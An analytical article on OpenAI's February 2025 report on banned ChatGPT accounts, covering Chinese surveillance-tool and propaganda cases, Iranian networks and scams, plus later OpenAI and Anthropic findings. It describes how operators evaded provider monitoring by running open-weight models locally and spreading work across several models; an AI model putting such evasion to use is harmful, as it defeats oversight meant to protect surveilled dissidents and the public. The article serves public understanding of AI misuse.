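# OpenAI's February 2025 threat report: Peer Review, Sponsored Discontent and six other cases of misuse

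## From the first threat reports in 2024 to the report of February 2025

On 21 February 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), a 35-page report on eight groups of ChatGPT accounts that it had banned for using its models for surveillance, propaganda, hacking and fraud. Technology companies publish such threat reports to describe accounts they have removed for misuse, set out the evidence and give their judgement of who ran the accounts. Investigators call that judgement attribution and state it with a degree of confidence, such as "likely". Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, wrote the report with Albert Zhang, Matthew Richard and Nathaniel Hartley.

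Two cases that pointed to China made the news. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*, published the same day as the report, opened with them and covered the other six in one sentence. In Sponsored Discontent, the operators used ChatGPT to write anti-American articles in Spanish, which Latin American news sites then ran. Nimmo told reporters that, as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had caught a Chinese influence operation doing this before. In Peer Review, the operators wrote sales material for a social media listening tool, software that collects and analyses posts from many platforms. They claimed that the tool had sent reports of protests to the Chinese security services.

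### The reports of 2024

OpenAI's series of threat reports began on 14 February 2024, when the company announced, in a disclosure with Microsoft's threat intelligence team, that it had closed the accounts of five state-affiliated hacking groups. Two were from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly used its services to look up public information, translate texts, find coding errors and run basic coding tasks. This was consistent with earlier tests in which GPT-4, then the company's leading model, gave attackers little beyond what publicly available tools already offered. OpenAI also promised to inform the public about such misuse "when warranted", which left it free to choose which cases to disclose.

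On 30 May OpenAI turned to propaganda with *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which covers five organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Two came from Russia, one from Iran and one from a commercial company in Israel. The fifth was Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Beijing network of fake accounts, which Meta linked in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The models helped the operators write more, with fewer language errors, but did not help them gain a real audience. Some operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts so that the posts would look popular. OpenAI conceded that it does not always know how operators distribute what its models produce.

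OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) followed on 16 August, a week after Microsoft published its own findings on the same operation, Storm-2035. The October report, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), was much broader. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), the announcement of 9 October, counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. The company had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in the operators' ability to create new malware or build viral audiences. The case in the October report that reached the most people on social media was a hoax about the use of AI.

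The February 2025 report widened the range again with the first scam cases that OpenAI had published, according to the company's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

### How OpenAI builds a case study

OpenAI took the format of its case studies from Graphika, a firm that investigates online networks, where Nimmo used to be director of investigations. Graphika's "ABC" framework divides an operation into actor, behaviour and content. OpenAI replaced content with completions, the term for the text or code that a model returns in response to a prompt. "Actor" covers who the investigators think ran the accounts, "behaviour" covers how the operators worked (for example, in what language and at what hours) and where the output went, and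 "completions" covers what they generated. A last heading, "impact", covers the results.

OpenAI often bases its attributions on users' behaviour. It placed the Peer Review accounts in China partly because their users wrote prompts in Chinese and kept mainland Chinese business hours. Such clues can indicate a country, but they do not identify an employer and cannot by themselves distinguish a government office from a contractor hoping to sell to one.

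For influence operations, the impact heading usually includes a rating on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. Investigators seldom know what an operation is trying to achieve, so they cannot easily judge whether it succeeded. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed to rate something they can observe from the moment a post appears, namely how far the material has spread:

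1. The operation spreads within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities.
4. It breaks out of social media altogether, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. High-profile individuals, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
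6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

None of the five operations in the May 2024 report scored above 2, and Storm-2035 scored at the low end of 2. The February 2025 report applied the scale to its three influence cases and gave Sponsored Discontent a 4. Ratings that high remained rare. In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian operation 5 and an Iranian one 4. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) presented them as the first high-impact campaigns that the company had reported, but Sponsored Discontent had already received a 4 in February 2025.

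A rating describes an operation's reach but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Brookings presented this as the scale's advantage, since analysts can use it without measuring how the targets behave. But DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still treated the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that seek to go viral but falls short for those that don't need wide exposure. The paper cites Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which called in April 2025 for new frameworks to assess operations that work by building relationships. OpenAI met the same difficulty in a case involving an X account named Focus Lens News, where it rated only the public-facing part and found too little evidence to assess the covert part.

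Even the rating of 4 for Sponsored Discontent does not quite fit Nimmo's definition, because the operators placed the Spanish articles directly in newspapers, possibly by paying, and the articles did not spread there from social media. OpenAI based the rating on the wide readership of the news sites and could not establish how many people engaged with the articles.

### The eight cases

The report includes two cases with possible links to North Korea, one about fraudulent job applications and one about hacking tools. It also includes two scams that appear to have run from Cambodia, a pig butchering scam and a task scam. In pig butchering, or romance baiting, the scammer builds a false romance or friendship and then draws the victim into a fake investment. In a task scam, the scammer offers easy paid online work and then demands a payment before the victim can withdraw the supposed earnings.

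| Case | Likely origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer Review | China | Sales pitches and code for a social media monitoring tool | None |
| Deceptive employment scheme | Possibly North Korea (job fraud) | CVs, references and interview answers for invented applicants | None |
| Sponsored Discontent | China | English comments against a dissident; Spanish articles against the US | 4 |
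| Pig-butchering scam | Cambodia (romance and investment) | Translating chats; writing comments and flirtatious replies | None |
| Iranian influence nexus | Iran | Tweets and articles for outlets of two known operations | Low 2 |
| Cyber threat actors | Possibly North Korea (hacking) | Research on intrusion tools; debugging code | None |
| Ghana election operation | A firm with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana | Articles and comments for one presidential candidate | 2 |
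| Task scam | Cambodia (fake online jobs) | Translating chats between Urdu and English | None |

### The "unique vantage point"

OpenAI's October 2024 report gave a reason for AI companies to investigate misuse, even though email providers and social networks already do. It divided an operation into phases. Operators first acquire internet access, email addresses and social media accounts from what OpenAI calls upstream providers, and at the end they release finished posts or malware through downstream platforms. They most often used ChatGPT in between, to draft, translate and debug. The AI company therefore has the drafts and the user's other work from the same period, while an email provider may know who registered an account and a social network has the finished post.

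Sponsored Discontent best illustrates how seeing an actor's use of AI can help OpenAI connect separate activities. The actor who wrote the Spanish articles also wrote English comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, which fake accounts posted on X. From the comments alone, OpenAI might have attributed the whole operation to Spamouflage. In the briefing that Axios covered, Nimmo told reporters that OpenAI could not have linked the tweets to the articles if it had not seen how the actor was using ChatGPT. An example from 2024 is stronger evidence because another company confirmed it. OpenAI had traced Storm-2035 to an Instagram account and shared the finding. Meta, which owns Instagram, then linked that account to a 2021 Iranian campaign.

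OpenAI can't see what an operator does with another company's model or with an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't monitor its use. In the Peer Review case, the model specified in the code for the monitoring tool was mostly Meta's Llama, which is open-weight. *AI propaganda factories*, an essay in the newsletter TechLetters, argues that serious operators will run small local models because companies can easily detect, limit or shut down the use of models on their own servers. It concludes that periodic threat reports will miss the activity that matters.

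Later cases partly support this. In October 2025 OpenAI described operators who moved between several models, and it could connect one influence operation to an actor it had banned a year earlier only because Anthropic had published its own findings. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote about a user associated with Chinese law enforcement whose colleagues apparently ran large influence operations with locally deployed models. But the user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on those operations, and OpenAI learned of the campaign from those reports.

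### Four grades of evidence

Readers can infer four grades of evidence from the wording of the February 2025 report, although OpenAI does not sort its evidence by strength. Most cases combine evidence of more than one grade.

The firmest evidence is the users' prompts and the model's outputs. When OpenAI writes that an account debugged code or translated a chat from Urdu into English, it is describing its own records. It is therefore unlikely to be wrong about what the user typed, though it can misjudge what the user intended.

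A second grade of evidence comes from matching a ChatGPT account's outputs to public texts, such as bylined articles or Instagram comments. Readers can look at the public texts themselves. Some matches are looser. For one Iranian account, the published texts differed from the ones ChatGPT had produced, and OpenAI relied on its own models to judge that they were very likely rewrites.

Operators' own claims need more caution, because what they write in a prompt may be false. The descriptions of the Peer Review tool read like sales pitches, whose writers had reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI states that it could not verify them. Another text from the same group, apparently an end-of-year performance review, credited its subject with writing phishing emails for clients in China, and an employee may exaggerate in a performance review too. The same problem arises in fraud cases. A year later, OpenAI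 estimated that one scam took in thousands of dollars a day, but warned that the figure came from the scammers' own inputs.

The evidence is weakest for activity that OpenAI could not see and could only infer. The company did not know whether anyone had used the monitoring tool's code. In the pig-butchering case, it read conversations that mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars. It could not see whether the money moved, but concluded that at least some victims had probably lost money.

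### What outsiders can check

The report's main limit is that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the account data. It includes finished posts, screenshots and summaries, but not the conversation logs behind them. Only two of the eight case studies give even a rough number of accounts: five for the Iranian case and "dozens" for the employment scheme. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. The October 2024 report called its case studies a sample, and the later figure of over 40 networks counts only those that the company had reported, so neither shows how common misuse is.

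OpenAI has an interest in how these cases look. On the web page that launched the report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tied the work to building "democratic AI" and to keeping authoritarian regimes from using AI to amass power. They also called OpenAI the first AI research lab to publish reports of this kind. The report's executive summary names only the two Chinese cases. In June 2026 OpenAI published findings on Chinese-origin operations directed at the company and at American data centres, so it was a target of the operations it was investigating. OpenAI also benefits from its recurring finding that its models gave hackers no new capability, which outsiders cannot test without the prompts.

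This interest probably affects which cases OpenAI selects and what it emphasises more than the facts of any single case. OpenAI has published cases that do little to support a story about democracies and their adversaries, including the Israeli case of May 2024 and the election campaign in Ghana. It also rated most influence operations as failures, although a company that wanted to dramatise the threat could have presented them as more serious.

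Readers can check some of the evidence themselves. OpenAI listed 19 headlines from Sponsored Discontent with the names of the news outlets, and it named several websites from the Iranian and Ghanaian cases. A reader who finds one of the articles can confirm that it exists and see who is named as its author, but cannot confirm that ChatGPT produced it or that its author worked in China. Other companies can check more because they have their own data. After OpenAI shared its findings on the pig-butchering accounts, Meta traced related activity to a new scam compound in Cambodia. OpenAI also shared links to previously unknown malware from one of the North Korea-related cases, and several security vendors now detect the files.

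Goldstein and DiResta (2024) responded to OpenAI's first report on influence operations with *Propagandists are using AI too*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that such reporting should become the norm across the industry and that companies should also share data. Publication alone leaves the public to take attributions on trust, but a company or researcher with access to the underlying data could test them.

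## Peer Review and later requests for surveillance tools

Peer Review is the only case in the February 2025 report that OpenAI classed as surveillance. The company chose the name because the operators promoted and reviewed surveillance tools. It based its conclusion that they "likely originated in China" on their behaviour and on "other findings" that it did not describe.

Besides the Chinese prompts and the mainland office hours, OpenAI noted that the volume and variety of the requests suggested manual work rather than automation. In one instance, several people may have shared an account. Manual use makes the office hours stronger evidence of location, because people mostly type during their own working day, while a script can run at any time. The same clues would also fit Chinese speakers in Singapore or Taiwan, which share the mainland's time zone, so the published evidence supports nothing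 stronger than "likely".

### What the accounts did

The operators used ChatGPT much as people had earlier used search engines, to look for public information about American think tanks and about politicians and officials in Australia, Cambodia and the United States. They also had it translate and analyse screenshots of English-language documents. Some were announcements of protests in Western cities for the rights of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in north-western China, and the operators may have copied them from social media. Others appeared to deal with diplomacy and government in the Indo-Pacific. OpenAI could not tell whether these documents were authentic or how the operators had obtained them.

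The operators also used ChatGPT to write comments about American politics and Chinese dissident organisations, notably Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Occasionally they asked it to write as an English speaker called "Thompson". OpenAI did not find any of these comments online, and very little of the group's output seemed meant for publication.

The remaining work was on the monitoring tool. The protest announcements that the operators were translating were the kind of material the tool was supposed to find. This shows a practical interest in such protests, independent of the sales texts. It does not show that the tool had found the announcements, since a developer preparing a demonstration would need similar samples.

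### The "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant"

The operators' sales texts gave the tool this name and described a process with three steps:

1. The tool collects posts and comments from platforms such as X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit.
2. It picks out conversations about Chinese political and social topics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China.
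3. It passes the resulting insights to the Chinese authorities.

The operators also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that such insights had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in Germany, Britain, the United States and elsewhere. These claims are weak evidence because they come from a seller, but if true, they would mean the tool was already being used against people exercising their rights in democracies.

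The code came from a separate account in the same group, whose user asked ChatGPT to debug and modify it. The model that appeared most often in the code was "llama3.1:8b", run through Ollama. Llama 3.1 is a family of open-weight models from Meta, and "8b" is the smallest version, with about eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It runs on a good desktop computer. Ollama is a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's own machine, where other software can send them text and receive answers.

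ChatGPT helped to repair the program, while Llama was meant to analyse the posts and write text about them. With this set-up, neither the posts nor the resulting reports would pass through OpenAI's or Meta's servers. OpenAI saw no evidence of the tool running on its own models, but that doesn't show whether the tool was ever used or even worked.

OpenAI thus knows that someone was working on code for such a tool and someone was writing texts to sell it, but not whether, how or where anyone deployed the code. It has not identified a client or any official who received a report. The performance review that mentioned phishing emails for clients came from the user who debugged the code. This suggests that the user was more likely a contractor's employee than a security service officer, although OpenAI did not draw this conclusion.

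### Where press accounts went further

Some news stories presented the operators' claims as findings. Metz (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*, a *New York Times* article, that OpenAI had found evidence that a Chinese security operation "had built" the tool. OpenAI had concluded that the operators were in China but had not linked them to a security service. It had seen code in progress and did not know whether the tool had been finished. The executive summary of OpenAI's report may have encouraged the stronger reading by referring to "an apparent surveillance operation". Metz also reported that Nimmo's team believed the tool was based on Llama, while the report describes only which model the code specified most often.

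Nover's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, published by GZERO Media, used "Peer Review" as the name of the tool itself. It also said that the debugging requests had alerted OpenAI, although OpenAI's report does not explain how the company found the accounts. The headline of Weilage's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"* (2025) wrongly said that the tool used ChatGPT, though the article correctly attributed it to a non-OpenAI model. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as an allegation about a system "deployed by Chinese state-linked actors", but OpenAI could not establish that the tool had been deployed.

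### The dispute over open-weight models

Nimmo called the case a "troubling glimpse" of a non-democratic actor trying to use American AI for non-democratic purposes, according to The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Critics of open-weight models found the use of Llama more troubling, because OpenAI could end the debugging help by closing the ChatGPT accounts, but nobody could withdraw a model that the operators had already downloaded. Some China hawks in the United States were already criticising Meta for releasing its models openly, which they believed helped Chinese AI companies advance.

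Meta replied that if its model was involved, it was probably one of many available to the users, including models made in China. It added that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones, so restricting some Western technology might do little to stop bad actors. The Peer Review accounts offer some support for this. The user who debugged the monitoring code also referred to Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba Cloud, and to a model from DeepSeek, both Chinese companies. OpenAI mentioned these references alongside other code, apparently for malware analysis, so they do not show that either model was considered for the Qianyue tool.

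Both sides can be right. Running a model locally prevents its developer from seeing how it is used, as the critics fear, but withholding Llama might not have stopped the project, since someone who already uses Ollama can switch to another open-weight model with little work. The companies also had commercial reasons for their positions. Meta was defending its product strategy. OpenAI kept its models proprietary at the time and had been warning American politicians about Chinese AI, although it was also considering open releases.

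It is unclear why one group would use so many models. "Maybe they wanted to break up their signal," Nimmo told Axios, meaning that if operators spread their work across several models, each company sees only part of it. He offered this as one of several possible reasons and noted that the group had "at least" mentioned the models, which does not prove it used them. Cost, habit or the strengths of each model could explain the mixture equally well.

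### The proposals of October 2025

Sales texts and performance reviews soon turned up in other Chinese cases. In June 2025 OpenAI described one operation that used ChatGPT to write performance reviews about its propaganda work and another that used it for marketing materials, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Such documents help investigators because they describe activity that investigators cannot see.

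In October 2025 Nimmo and colleagues described two more proposals for surveillance systems and cited Peer Review as an earlier example of the same type. One user, who may have been connecting from China through a VPN, wanted promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe". The tool would scan TikTok and five of the platforms named in the Qianyue texts for ethnic, religious and political content and for what the user called extremist speech. The user said the tool was for a government client.

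The other proposal was for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". It would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people they classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were about to travel. The proposal did not define "high-risk". OpenAI judged that this user was likely connected to a government entity, a closer link to the state than it had found in Peer Review. The user asked for help with a general proposal but not with building the system. OpenAI could not confirm that a Chinese government entity had used either tool.

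Other users with apparent government links tried to investigate particular people. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not contain the answers. OpenAI thought all this activity came from individuals using ChatGPT on their own, not from institutions adopting it.

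The "probe" closely resembles the Qianyue tool. Both were supposed to read several Western platforms and came with promotional texts, and in both cases the users had ChatGPT help with preparation but not with the monitoring. The similarity makes it more plausible that the Peer Review operators were selling into a real market, but it does not make their claims of success more credible, because competition for government contracts gives sellers more reason to exaggerate.

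### The "cyber special operations" account

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a user associated with Chinese law enforcement whose status reports revealed a much larger campaign. In mid-October 2025, this user had asked ChatGPT to plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on the same operation.

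The user called such work "cyber special operations". One report mentioned 300 operators in the user's province working on Chinese and foreign platforms, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China. The teams supposedly used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight language models from China, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, but pointed to its earlier cases of users in China who wanted to monitor social media with open-weight models.

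OpenAI could check more here than in Peer Review because some of the operations had left public traces. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023. The user also described fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, and OpenAI found five impersonating one of them, Hui Bo, all created on the same day. A hashtag from the Takaichi report appeared in small quantities on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv.

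The user also recorded that of more than 50,000 posts one unit had made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. These poor results make the reports somewhat more credible, because people who invent achievements for their superiors rarely include such figures.

These checks support the user's account of what the teams posted but not the claims about their software. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reported that the Takaichi campaign had probably used locally hosted Chinese models. OpenAI's written report shows only that the campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT.

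The account makes Peer Review's plan to monitor social media with a model on the operators' own computers look less unusual. It also gives Meta's argument some support, since the language models the user named were Chinese. But the account describes an experiment that a police employee claimed to know of in late 2025, so it cannot show whether another group's code was in use by February 2025.

### "Tech and Tariffs" and the cases after it

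OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published on 10 June 2026, describes another request for a monitoring system, from a group of accounts called "Tech and Tariffs" that mainly produced comments and cartoons against American trade and technology policy. The users asked for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" information posted by "key persons", keep logs, download videos for analysis and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it for surveillance.

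The users' vocabulary resembled that of people who work in China's public security system. They asked for assessments of the risks to public opinion from events such as protests, petitions and police incidents. OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. It was more specific about another group in the report, "Data Center Bandwagon", whose operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company working for provincial governments in China. The Peer Review sales texts would suit that sort of company, although its known work was propaganda, not surveillance.

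In October 2025, OpenAI described the author of the Uyghur travel proposal as a user "likely connected to a government entity". In its June 2026 report, OpenAI summarized the case by saying that "Chinese government entities" had asked for help with the proposal, but gave no new evidence for this stronger attribution.

The later cases show that other people in China, some with likely ties to the state, asked for similar systems. OpenAI did not connect any of their accounts to the Peer Review group, report seeing the Qianyue tool again or identify anyone who had bought it. The cases also do not independently confirm the Peer Review findings, because they too rest on OpenAI's reading of its own users' prompts.

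OpenAI's disclosures in August and October 2026 concerned countries other than China. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) covered the August case, and *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) covered the October cases. The most relevant new evidence about China came from Anthropic.

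Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic presented the cases as notable examples rather than typical misuse. In one, Chinese government users had Claude rate social media posts by political sensitivity and then pick possible targets for "control", according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Control could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring of a person's movements and communications. A single intelligence office for religious affairs had replaced many teams of analysts and used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. A state security bureau had written an internal manual on using AI for surveillance.

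This is stronger evidence of actual surveillance than anything in Peer Review, because the analysis ran on Claude and Anthropic could observe it. The manual also suggests use by institutions, whereas in October 2025 OpenAI had seen only individual users. But the users and the model were different, and the activity became known more than a year after the Qianyue sales texts.

Anthropic's findings also bear on the dispute over open-weight models. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some actors had moved to open-source models when Claude's safeguards or account bans hindered them. In Mali, a consultant for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiled dossiers on people from mobile operators' data, but the government deployed it locally with other models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*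 pointed out that banning the account therefore did not affect the finished system. A ban would not affect the Qianyue tool either if anyone completed it.

### Chinese government replies

The Bloomberg story on the February 2025 report quotes Meta but no Chinese official. Chinese officials did answer questions about three of OpenAI's later reports:

- **October 2025:** Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China opposed "groundless attacks and slanders", in a story carried by the American broadcaster KRDO.
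- **February 2026:** Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said on 26 February that she was not familiar with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation". The reply appears in Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*.
- **June 2026:** The embassy said that it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to Reuters' *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says*. It added that Beijing was working to make AI "a force for good and for all".

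The quoted replies are general denials that don't address any particular tool, company or account, so outsiders can't check them against OpenAI's evidence.

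## Influence operations: Sponsored Discontent, the Iranian accounts and the Ghana election

Sponsored Discontent, unlike Peer Review, mainly produced material for publication. It placed at least 19 articles with newspapers and news sites, so it was the only influence operation in the February 2025 report that could reach a large existing readership.

### From a Chinese text to a Peruvian newspaper

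The operator asked ChatGPT to translate publicly available Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them. News sites then published the results, often on the same day. Almost all the sites credited the same individual, whom OpenAI did not name. Some bylines connected this person to Jilin Yousen Culture Communication, which OpenAI believes to be a Chinese company, and some sites described the person as its legal representative.

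The ChatGPT user was probably supplying the newspapers, because the user began with Chinese text and ended with the Spanish version that appeared in print. A reader who had found one of the articles online would have started by pasting in Spanish text. This sequence does not show that the person in the byline was the user, or that the company ran the accounts.

The articles covered American news about crime, homelessness, drugs, discrimination and foreign policy, and often presented a problem as proof that the country's leaders or its whole society had failed. They criticised both main parties. The operator was especially active before Peru hosted the 2024 forum of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies. The timing is consistent with a campaign aimed at Peruvian readers, but it isn't enough to identify who commissioned the campaign.

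OpenAI listed 19 headlines it had matched to the operator's output: 14 from Peru, two each from Mexico and Ecuador, and one from Spain. Its description of the case, however, mentions only Latin America.

| Outlet | Country | Articles | One of the headlines, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| La República | Peru | 6 | The silent screams under the yoke of fentanyl |
| Wapa | Peru | 3 | The tragic reality of the homelessness problem in the United States |
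| El Popular | Peru | 3 | The crazy logic of US sanctions against a Palestinian activist |
| Líbero | Peru | 2 | The absurd scene of masculinity |
| El Universal | Mexico | 2 | A murderer's luxury: the surgery paid for by taxpayers |
| Extra | Ecuador | 1 | The food security problem in American society and its impact on schools |
| Expreso | Ecuador | 1 | The tragedy of the United States: when the truth is covered up |
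| El Plural | Spain | 1 | The shadow of violence in Brooklyn |

Three of the four Peruvian outlets, La República, El Popular and Líbero, belong to one company, according to EMIS's *Grupo La Republica Publicaciones S.A. (Peru)*, a business profile updated in October 2024. Media Ownership Monitor's *Gustavo Adolfo Mohme Seminario*, based on research from 2016, names Mohme as the majority shareholder in all the group's companies. Those three titles published 11 of the 14 Peruvian articles. Wapa, which published the other three, is not among the newspapers that EMIS lists. One arrangement with one publisher could therefore account for more than half of all the known articles, and the operators may not have needed to persuade several editors separately.

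### Signs of payment

One of the Wapa articles carried the label "patrocinado", Spanish for "sponsored". The operator also had ChatGPT translate references to Spanish-language receipts from a Latin American news organisation. OpenAI concluded from this that some of the articles may have been paid for, and named the operation Sponsored Discontent for that reason. It did not mention the label on any other article, publish a price or identify a payer.

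Internal documents from a Russian operation give an idea of what such space can cost. According to Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, the operation reportedly paid $10,600 for 20 articles on Realpolitik, an Argentine news site, or $530 an article. The site's director, Santiago Sautel, said that it regularly ran opinion columns and that he and his colleagues did not know who had pitched, written or accepted these. A publisher may honestly not know the client if intermediaries handle the placements, so invoices would be better evidence than a denial.

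None of the newspapers on OpenAI's list appears to have responded publicly. La República announced an agreement in June 2024 to produce content with China Media Group, the Chinese state broadcaster, according to Diálogo, a US military publication. Paolo Benza, a Peruvian journalist, told Diálogo that the newspaper had agreed to become a "propaganda arm of the Chinese regime". The agreement is not evidence that the newspaper knew who had written the Sponsored Discontent articles, and Diálogo has its own interest in exposing Chinese influence in the region because it is published by the US military.

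Pro-Beijing material had appeared in the Peruvian press before Sponsored Discontent. Alberro's *Peru*, a study for the American democracy organisation Freedom House, described special inserts and opinion pieces in Peruvian outlets between 2019 and 2021. Most content from Chinese state media was clearly labelled, and the study found no evidence of Chinese disinformation campaigns reaching Peruvian news consumers in that period. Sponsored Discontent, by contrast, attacked the United States through articles whose origin most readers could not have recognised.

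The articles were only partly covert, since some named a Chinese company in the byline. OpenAI headed the case "Influence activity" and reserved "Covert influence operation" for Ghana. Many of the articles dealt with real events and problems, but readers were not told that the same operator was using false identities to attack a Chinese dissident.

### The comments against Cai Xia

Cai Xia is a former professor at the Central Party School, where the Chinese Communist Party trains its officials. The operator typically gave ChatGPT one of her tweets or videos, or a media report mentioning her, and asked for a reply. Some replies disputed her knowledge of Taiwan, the internet or Chinese literature and history. Others accused her of visa irregularities. X accounts whose owners claimed to be American or Indian then posted the replies. Most of these accounts had few followers, and OpenAI saw no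 sign that the replies drew much genuine response.

An outside investigator who saw these comments would probably have suspected Spamouflage and would have had no reason to look for Spanish articles about American homelessness. The comments and articles differed in language, subject, platform and supposed author, and were linked only by the ChatGPT accounts used to generate them.

The shared accounts do not show why one operator did both jobs. A single Chinese client may have wanted both, or a contractor may have served two clients from the same office. OpenAI did not link Jilin Yousen to the Chinese state, and wrote that the company had not previously been linked to deceptive social media activity.

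### Does bought space count as a breakout?

OpenAI counted paid articles as equivalent to real news coverage when it rated Sponsored Discontent a 4. When a journalist picks up a false story from social media, it is a sign that the operation has convinced someone outside it. A paid article shows only that the operators had money and the publisher was willing to sell them space.

The high rating may still be justified, because the scale describes how far material has spread, whatever the means. Readers may also trust an article in a familiar newspaper more than a stranger's post on X, especially if the article has no sponsorship label. OpenAI contrasted the placements with a Chinese attempt to reach Spanish speakers in 2020, when Spamouflage had some short-lived success with Twitter accounts.

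The articles' readership is hard to judge, because the number of visitors to La República's website does not show how many opened an article there about American hotel workers. OpenAI also did not report that other media had quoted the articles or that readers had shared them.

Such a rating can depend heavily on unverified appearances. Stop News, for example, was a Russian operation whose activity was consistent with the work of a marketing company. In October 2024 OpenAI rated it 3, largely because it seemed to have set up "information partnerships" with British websites. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the websites to add content without the administrators' knowledge. In October 2025 Nimmo and colleagues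 accepted this and lowered the rating to 2.

By then Stop News was also using ChatGPT to write scripts for videos with an AI-generated newsreader. The newsreader's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI kept the operation's rating at 2 because it saw no evidence that people had shared the videos more widely or that the media had cited them. It rated Sponsored Discontent 4, although that operation had no known page views.

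The Stop News correction does not apply directly here, since the Latin American publishers probably knew they were running the articles, even if they did not know who was behind them. But the comparison makes the rating of 4 look too high. The rating is best read as a measure of the outlets that ran the articles, and as an upper limit on the operation's reach. The publishers could give a better estimate, because they should have both the invoices and the page views.

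### One operator for two Iranian networks

The Iranian case was much smaller, and is notable for a connection between two operations that investigators had treated as separate. Reuters exposed one, the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), in 2018. The other is STORM-2035, Microsoft's name for a group of websites in Arabic, English, French and Spanish.

OpenAI had acted against both in 2024. In May it reported that IUVM had used its models to write and translate articles for the network's website. In August it banned accounts that were producing articles and social media comments for STORM-2035, including some about the American presidential election. By February 2025 it had banned five more accounts:

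- One wrote long articles for al-Sarira, a website that outside researchers had linked to STORM-2035.
- Two wrote tweets for al-Sarira's X account and for two other X accounts.
- One wrote a small number of Spanish articles for La Línea Roja, another site in the STORM-2035 group.
- One wrote French texts for Critique Politique, also a STORM-2035 site, and English articles for IUVM Press.

The last of these accounts connected Critique Politique with IUVM Press. As far as OpenAI knew, nobody had publicly made that connection before. The company suggested a relationship "at least on the operator level" and described the overlap as small and isolated.

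That caution is justified, because an account can show that the same person, or people sharing a login, wrote for both networks, but not that the networks had the same management. A freelance writer may work for two unrelated clients, and an agency may sell its services to both. Shared command is also possible, but establishing it would take evidence such as common instructions or payments, and OpenAI reported neither. The finding also depends on earlier researchers having assigned the two websites to the right networks.

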